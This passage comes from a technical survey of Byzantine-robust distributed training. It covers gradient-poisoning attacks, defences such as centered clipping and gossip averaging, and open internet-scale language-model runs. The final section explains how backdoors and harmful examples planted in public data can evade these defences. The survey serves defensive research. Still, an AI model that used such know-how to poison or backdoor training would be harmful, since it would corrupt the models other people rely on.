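when $T$ is large. The second term goes to zero as training continues, and the first stays. Newer methods keep such a term too. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, analyse worker momentum with steps of fixed length, for models whose gradients can change very abruptly. Their bound on the gradient ends in $4\kappa\zeta$, where κ measures the quality of the aggregation rule, and this term disappears only if ζ is zero.

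### When one model suits everyone

Karimireddy and colleagues found a way around the limit by changing the assumption behind it. The bound ζ² lets honest workers disagree by the same amount everywhere, even at the best parameters. They replaced it with

$$\mathbb{E}_j\|\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x)\|^2 \le B^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

so that disagreement must shrink along with the overall gradient. At the optimum the overall gradient is zero, and every honest worker's gradient must then be zero as well. In other words, one set of parameters suits everyone. This is possible in an overparameterised model, which has more than enough parameters to fit all the training data. A small language model may have to trade Finnish against Portuguese, while a large one can learn both. Near the end of training the honest workers then all send vectors close to zero, and an attacker has little room left to hide.

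Under this condition, training can reach the optimum despite the attackers, provided that

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

This requirement is strict. Even for an excellent rule with $c = 1$, $B^2$ must stay below 1/6 when 10% of workers are Byzantine. Honest gradients may then typically differ from their average by at most 41% of its length, and workers that each hold one digit could easily exceed that. The researchers measured $B^2$ in networks of several widths and found that it fell as the networks grew. They consider it realistic that a large model can fit everyone's data. But adding parameters won't help if two workers label the same input differently, as two hospitals might with the same kind of scan.

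This theorem does not cover centered clipping. The proof requires a rule that automatically becomes more accurate as the honest vectors get closer together, but centered clipping has a radius that someone must set by hand. In the earlier example with ten workers and a radius of 0.5, the attacker can always shift the result by 0.05, even when the other nine agree exactly. In the experiments, the researchers set the radius to $10/(1-\beta)$, which generally worked well but failed under false labels with β = 0.99. They still recommended centered clipping in practice, and suggested the geometric median with bucketing and momentum where a good radius is hard to find. They left a version with a self-adjusting radius as an open problem.

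### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the differences between vectors only on average. In the example with four workers, one pairing in three leaves the buckets as far apart as the original vectors. Long training runs include many such rounds, which give attackers their best opportunities.

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each vector with the average of the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies a rule such as the median. Suppose a fifth worker joins the four in the example and sends 100. The median of the five values is 1, although the honest mean is 0. With mixing, each honest vector is averaged with the other three honest vectors, so all four become 0. The false vector becomes 25.25, and the median is now 0. All $n$ vectors remain, so the Byzantine share does not grow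 as it can with bucketing. But the server must compare every pair of vectors, as it does for Krum.

Allouah and colleagues proved that in every round, the mean squared distance between the honest workers' mixed vectors and the true honest average is at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance. This bound guarantees an improvement only if fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine.

They tested the method well beyond that range, with four Byzantine workers among 17 and very unevenly divided MNIST digits. Depending on the aggregation rule, the lowest accuracy across five attacks was 36% to 43% with bucketing and 70% to 79% with mixing. With the geometric median, bucketing lowered the worst result from 58% to 40%, although it beat mixing under three of the five attacks. The setting was hard for bucketing because pairing 17 workers makes nine buckets, and four attackers can contaminate four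 of them.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) point out that defences usually remove suspected workers and weight the rest equally, which can leave some labels with too little influence. Their server instead learns a weight for each worker during training, with a cap so that no worker dominates. To learn the weights, it sends the workers a trial model and asks for their errors on it. This adds a second exchange to each round and gives Byzantine workers another number to falsify.

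### A test with a newer optimiser

In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) tested worker momentum and bucketed aggregation with Muon, a recent optimiser. An optimiser turns the aggregated vector into a change of parameters. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and rescales it so that it acts about equally strongly in every direction. The main tests used CIFAR-10, divided very unevenly, with 25 workers, buckets of two and the geometric median.

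In the hardest test of the aggregation rule, five attackers saw the honest vectors and knew how the server would shuffle them. In each round they tried four forgeries on the server's rule and sent the one that turned its output farthest against the honest average. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% when the server used the geometric median, and from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes, when it used averaging instead. The geometric median clearly helped, but the model still lost more than half its accuracy even though the attackers had only four forgeries to choose from.

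Against milder attacks, averaging did at least as well as the geometric median in every comparison. If five of 25 workers send the reverse of the honest average, the plain average keeps the honest average's direction but has only (20 − 5)/25 = 60% of its length, and Muon's update does not depend on length. Tests with such attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether a defence is needed.

Most of Muon's advantage comes from faster learning within the 500 rounds allowed. Without attackers, it reached 88.0%, against 39.8% for ordinary gradient steps with the same momentum and aggregation. Under the mimic attack, the figures were 84.3% and 29.7%. For a fairer comparison, Malinovsky and colleagues continued training from the same trained model with Muon and with a simpler form of rescaling. Muon lost 1.9 points less under a strong reversal attack and 0.8 points less under another, though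 the smaller difference could be chance. Muon may therefore also make training slightly more resistant to attacks.

The study's results also don't clearly favor bucketing or mixing. Under the mimic attack, the coordinate-wise median reached 29.9% accuracy alone, 64.9% with buckets of two and 84.8% with mixing. But mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy under reversed gradients from 76.2% to 67.1%. With buckets of four, five attackers can contaminate five of the seven buckets, but accuracy was still higher than with buckets of two because these attacks were too mild to exploit a contaminated majority.

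Centered clipping did worse than in the MNIST tests. With Muon and no attackers, it reached 76.3% accuracy, about 12 points below the geometric median, possibly because the clipping radius didn't suit the task. Too much momentum also lowered accuracy. Under an attack that pushed each coordinate against the honest average, Muon reached 73.4% without momentum, 82.7% with β = 0.7, 74.0% with β = 0.9 and 51.0% with β = 0.97.

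As the theory predicts, differences in the honest workers' data lowered accuracy under attack. With eight Byzantine workers using inner-product manipulation, accuracy was 90.1% when the honest workers' data were nearly alike and 69.1% when they differed strongly. Attacks also harmed some classes more than others. When five attackers pushed against the honest average, mean accuracy over the ten classes fell from 88.0% to 74.0%, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

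## From a trusted server to open collaborative training

The methods described so far need a server that combines the workers' vectors correctly and can see each one. Jaggi, Karimireddy and He hid the individual vectors from the server in 2020 and removed the server altogether in 2022. Other researchers then applied centered clipping to volunteer training, where strangers contribute their computers to a shared project.

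### Hiding the updates

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, divide the server's job between two machines so that neither holds a readable gradient. Each worker splits its gradient into two random shares that add up to it. A worker whose gradient is 1.0 might send 37.2 to the first server and −36.2 to the second. To compute a plain sum, each server adds up its shares, and the second sends its total to the first, which adds the two totals to get the sum of the gradients. The second server gets no information about the gradients.

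Robust rules also need the distances between gradients. Computing these involves multiplication, which the servers can't do on their shares separately, so they use a standard cryptographic technique in which random numbers prepared in advance let two parties multiply hidden values. The second server obtains the squared distance between every pair of gradients and nothing else about them. It runs Krum or another distance-based rule, turns the outcome into a weight for each worker, and splits the weights into shares too. The servers then compute the weighted sum together, and only the first can read it. The result is identical to what the rule would give without the secrecy.

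The second server learns which workers' gradients resemble each other. He and colleagues consider this a minor leak for large networks, because the distances between gradients don't show which parameters differ. The published result can reveal more, since Krum sends everyone one worker's complete gradient, though anonymously. Rules that average many workers' gradients suit this protocol better.

Both servers must follow the protocol and must not combine their shares, because adding the two shares of a gradient reveals it. The paper is inconsistent about collusion between servers and workers. Its security model allows for it, but its description of the servers assumes they have no incentive to collude. Secrecy roughly doubles the amount of data workers upload. The robust version also requires a separate secure computation for each pair of workers. This added a moderate amount of time in a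 simulation with five workers, which form ten pairs, but a thousand workers would form 499,500.

### Training without a server

In their 2022 paper on ClippedGossip, He and colleagues consider workers that can reach only their neighbours, like sensors within radio range of each other. Each worker keeps its own copy of the model. In every round it updates the copy using worker momentum, sends the new parameters to its neighbours and mixes in theirs:

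$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\left(x_i^t + \mathrm{CLIP}(x_j^t - x_i^t,\ \tau_i)\right)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that worker $i$ gives to worker $j$, and each worker's weights, including the one for itself, add up to 1. CLIP limits each difference to length $\tau_i$, as in centered clipping, but the reference point is the worker's own model. If a worker at 1.0 gives equal weight to itself and to neighbours at 0.8, 1.2 and 50, plain mixing would move it to 13.25, while clipping with $\tau_i = 0.5$ would move it only to 1.125.

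The number of attackers matters less here than their position. A Byzantine worker can send a different message over each of its links, so He and colleagues measure δ_max, the largest share of its total weight that any honest worker gives to Byzantine neighbours. They also measure γ, which describes how well the honest workers are connected. It is 1 if all of them have direct links to each other and close to 0 if the network almost falls apart. Without attackers, each round of mixing multiplies the workers' distance from their average by at most $1-\gamma$. With attackers, and a suitable clipping radius, the mean squared distance falls from ρ² to at most

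$$\left(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\right)^2\rho^2$$

where $c$ is a constant. Mixing pulls the honest workers together, and the attackers can push them apart. The bound guarantees progress only if γ is larger than $c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$, which means that $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$ must stay below $1/c^2$. The same ratio appears in the training theorem, where the lasting error is of order $\delta_{\max}\zeta^2/\gamma^2$. If attackers hold 1% of the weight, the ratio is 0.04 when γ is 0.5 but 1 when γ is 0.1, so the bound allows the same attackers 25 times the error.

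One Byzantine worker can make agreement impossible in a badly connected network. Jaggi and colleagues prove this with two clusters of honest workers joined by a single link, and a Byzantine worker with one link to each cluster. Every worker holds a 0 or a 1, and they must all compute the average.

In one case, both clusters hold zeros, so the true average is 0, but the Byzantine worker tells the first cluster that it belongs to a third cluster full of ones. In the other case, the second cluster holds ones, so the true average is 0.5, and the Byzantine worker invents a cluster of zeros. The first cluster receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. With 1,000 workers in each cluster, the attacker controls two of about a million links.

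The attacker succeeds by inventing workers. A register of everyone's identity, with digital signatures on all messages, would expose them, but He and colleagues consider such a register unworkable in a general network where workers know only their neighbours. They recommend adding random links. In one of their two-cluster networks, a single extra link raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Without attackers, mixing is then certain to halve the disagreement within about 24 rounds, down from 45.

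Older robust rules failed in such networks even when every worker was honest. When one cluster held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, the geometric median and the trimmed mean reached only 50% accuracy in the first cluster, because workers there rejected the single message from the other cluster as an outlier. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain mixing.

Renaud Gaucher, Aymeric Dieuleveut and Hadrien Hendrikx later improved ClippedGossip in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024). Their version, CG+, combines it with a rule that ignores each worker's most distant neighbours. They proved a limit on how many attackers any method can tolerate at a given level of connectivity, and showed that CG+ reaches this limit while ClippedGossip does not.

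Jaggi comes closest to a public position on the security of shared training in the ClippedGossip paper, which he wrote with two other researchers. The three warn that poor connections "can vastly magnify the effect of bad actors" and that under extreme conditions no algorithm can guarantee success. They think this matters beyond machine learning because others have proposed decentralised agreement as a basis for digital democracy.

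### Volunteers who check each other

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues built centered clipping into a system for volunteers and small research groups in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2022). They cite the 2021 EPFL paper as the source of the rule, and thank Karimireddy for suggestions and He for the code.

Gorbunov and colleagues' system has no central server. Each worker combines one slice of the gradient, so with 16 workers, each receives a sixteenth of everyone's gradient, applies centered clipping to it and returns the result. Clipping limits the damage attackers can do in any one step, and the system relies on random inspections and bans to stop them from adding up small errors over many steps.

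A public random number determines which training examples each worker uses, so anyone with the dataset can reproduce that worker's gradient. Before the slices are combined, every worker publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits the worker to it. After the step, the workers jointly generate another random number, which nobody can predict or steer, and use it to choose one or more validators. Each validator spends the next step recomputing another worker's gradient. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the others repeat the computation and ban the accused worker if the report was right, or the validator if it was wrong.

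With seven attackers among 16 workers and one validator per step, an honest validator checks any given attacker in about 4% of steps (9/16 × 1/15). A single false gradient will usually go undetected, but an attacker who cheats in every step will soon be caught.

The workers who combine the slices might cheat as well. Centered clipping, repeated until it settles, gives a result $x$ at which the clipped differences cancel out:

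$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-x\|}\right)=0$$

Checking this directly would require sending every gradient to everyone. Instead, each worker publishes a single number, the component of its clipped difference along a random direction, and these numbers must add up to zero. The random inspections also cover these numbers, in case workers misreport them to protect a cheating worker.

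Bans also change how much attackers can slow training in theory. In the 2021 theorem, Byzantine workers slow training for as long as it runs. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that attackers can cheat only a limited number of times on average before others ban them. Training to a sufficiently high accuracy therefore takes about as many steps as it would without attackers.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with seven Byzantine workers among 16, strong clipping with one validator withstood every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators. Centered clipping with a trusted server and no inspections failed against most of the attacks. A larger test trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 machines, again with seven attackers. Some attacks raised the model's error considerably, but training returned to the earlier error level much faster than it had first reached it. This test left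 out "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation, which are hard to carry out efficiently across real machines. Gorbunov and colleagues report that the system also withstood the most effective attacks with 64 machines.

The method requires data that every worker can access, because a validator cannot recompute a gradient from a hospital's private scans. Shared data also avoid the error that is inevitable when workers hold different data, a limit for which Gorbunov and colleagues cite the EPFL group's 2020 preprint. The system therefore suits people who pool computing power to train on public text, but not organisations that want to learn from each other's confidential records.

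### Two open language-model runs in 2026

In 2026, two projects trained much larger language models with computers that outsiders contributed over the internet. Neither relied mainly on robust averaging.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could join the training without approval and earn rewards through the Bittensor blockchain. On several standard tests, the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens.

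A validator scored the workers' updates with a system called Gauntlet. It ran quick checks on every worker and, for some of them, measured how much the update reduced the model's error on a small sample of text. It also compared the reduction on text assigned to that worker with the reduction on other text. If the update helped more on the other text, the worker received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else or skipped its own data. This check would also make the mimic attack harder, since that attack relies on copying an honest worker.

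On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round and the validator selected 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The system then scaled each selected update relative to the median length, so that no worker could dominate by size alone, and took a plain average. Scaling serves some of the same purpose as clipping, but it doesn't stop an update from pointing in a harmful direction. To guard against that, the run depended on the scores and on the validator assigning them honestly. Lidin and colleagues don't cite the EPFL papers. Their results can't show how well Gauntlet resists attack, because nobody knows how many participants in an open run are trying to do harm.

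Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report on Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis Research trained over 40 days in May and June. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and up to about 60 took part at a time. A central gatekeeper, the Authorizer, had to approve every machine, although the company calls the run permissionless. It checked the machine's hardware and connection, whether others could reach it, and whether it was running an unmodified copy of the software. Approved machines received short-lived signed credentials, so the company could exclude a participant by refusing to renew them.

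Modified software caused under 0.5% of the 3.33 million rejected requests, a share that also includes outdated software, closed ports and invalid access tokens. Most rejected requests (89%) arrived when the run was full. Checking software protects less well than recomputing a worker's results, because the owner of a machine controls what runs on it.

Pluralis kept the most sensitive jobs for its own machines, which ran the first and last parts of the model and did all the averaging. Contributors sent in their parameters, which were weighted by the number of training examples each worker had processed. Because this averaging was not robust, security depended on keeping dishonest workers out. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised.

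They do document a link to Jaggi's laboratory, but it concerns communication rather than security. The company's previous run, Node0, used PowerSGD, a gradient compression method that Thijs Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi published in 2019. Pluralis-8B replaced it with a method that needs less frequent communication.

### When workers hold different layers

In all the training methods described so far, each worker handles the whole model. Pluralis instead split the layers of Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages, with several workers in each, so that no contributor had to store the whole model. A worker receives the previous stage's output for some text, runs its own layers on it and passes the results, called activations, to the next stage. Gradients travel back through the stages in reverse order.

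Robust averaging cannot protect these messages because it works on many estimates of the same quantity. Two workers in one stage are usually processing different texts, and the next stage needs the output for each text, so the median of the two outputs would be useless. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, lists Krum and centered clipping among the methods that don't fit this arrangement. Robust rules can still help when workers in the same stage average their parameters or gradients.

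Errors also spread from stage to stage. An honest worker that receives corrupted activations will produce strange output, and a simple detector might ban it instead of the attacker.

Sentinel puts trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations $h_t^{(r)}$ from its $d$ workers:

$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_t^{(r)}$$

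It measures how far each new message lies from this average in four ways, and flags the sender if any distance is unusually large. It does the same for gradients. When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the later verifiers so that they don't blame honest workers for the consequences. Repeated violations lead to a ban.

Memory of earlier rounds matters here, as it did in the 2021 paper. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the current round's average, most of the workers they flagged were honest, and training failed. When they used the running average in the same test, the system identified every attacker and flagged no honest workers.

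The main tests used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in 16 stages of eight workers, two of them malicious. Without verification, attacks on activations raised the final loss, a measure of the model's error, from about 3.8 to as much as 11.8. With Sentinel, the loss stayed below 3.85. Sentinel also caught an attack designed by someone who knew how it worked. But it completely missed attackers who reversed the signs of gradients, which raised the loss to between 3.89 and 3.99. In one test with a larger model, five of every eight workers it flagged were honest.

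Sentinel replaces the trusted server with several smaller assumptions: trusted verifiers, honest workers in the first and last stages, and an initial period without attackers.

### Fake identities, backdoors and majorities

Most of these guarantees assume a limit on the share of Byzantine workers, but one person may control many workers. Jaggi and colleagues set this problem aside in the ClippedGossip paper, and mention blockchains and proof that each participant is a distinct person as possible solutions. Gorbunov and colleagues require newcomers to compute correct gradients for many steps before their work is used. An attacker's influence then depends on computing power rather than the number of identities, so this doesn't stop someone with a great deal of computing power.

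The exact number of people who took part in the open runs is unknown. Covenant-72B counted at least 70 blockchain identities, which can change hands, and Pluralis counted applicants by internet address. The need for expensive hardware and a limit on places make fake participants harder to add, but don't rule them out.

These defenses can still miss backdoors. Gauntlet rewards updates that reduce the model's error on sampled text, but a backdoor need not affect that error. Recomputing gradients exposes workers that depart from their assigned calculation, but it doesn't catch harmful examples planted in the public dataset, because honest workers will compute the harmful gradients themselves.

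Dividing a model into stages also makes it easier for attackers to gain a majority. Sentinel's guarantee requires an honest majority in every stage, not just overall. If 48 of 128 workers are malicious, the other 80 form an honest majority overall. But if the system assigns the workers at random to 16 stages of eight, attackers will make up at least half of the workers in about a third of the stages.
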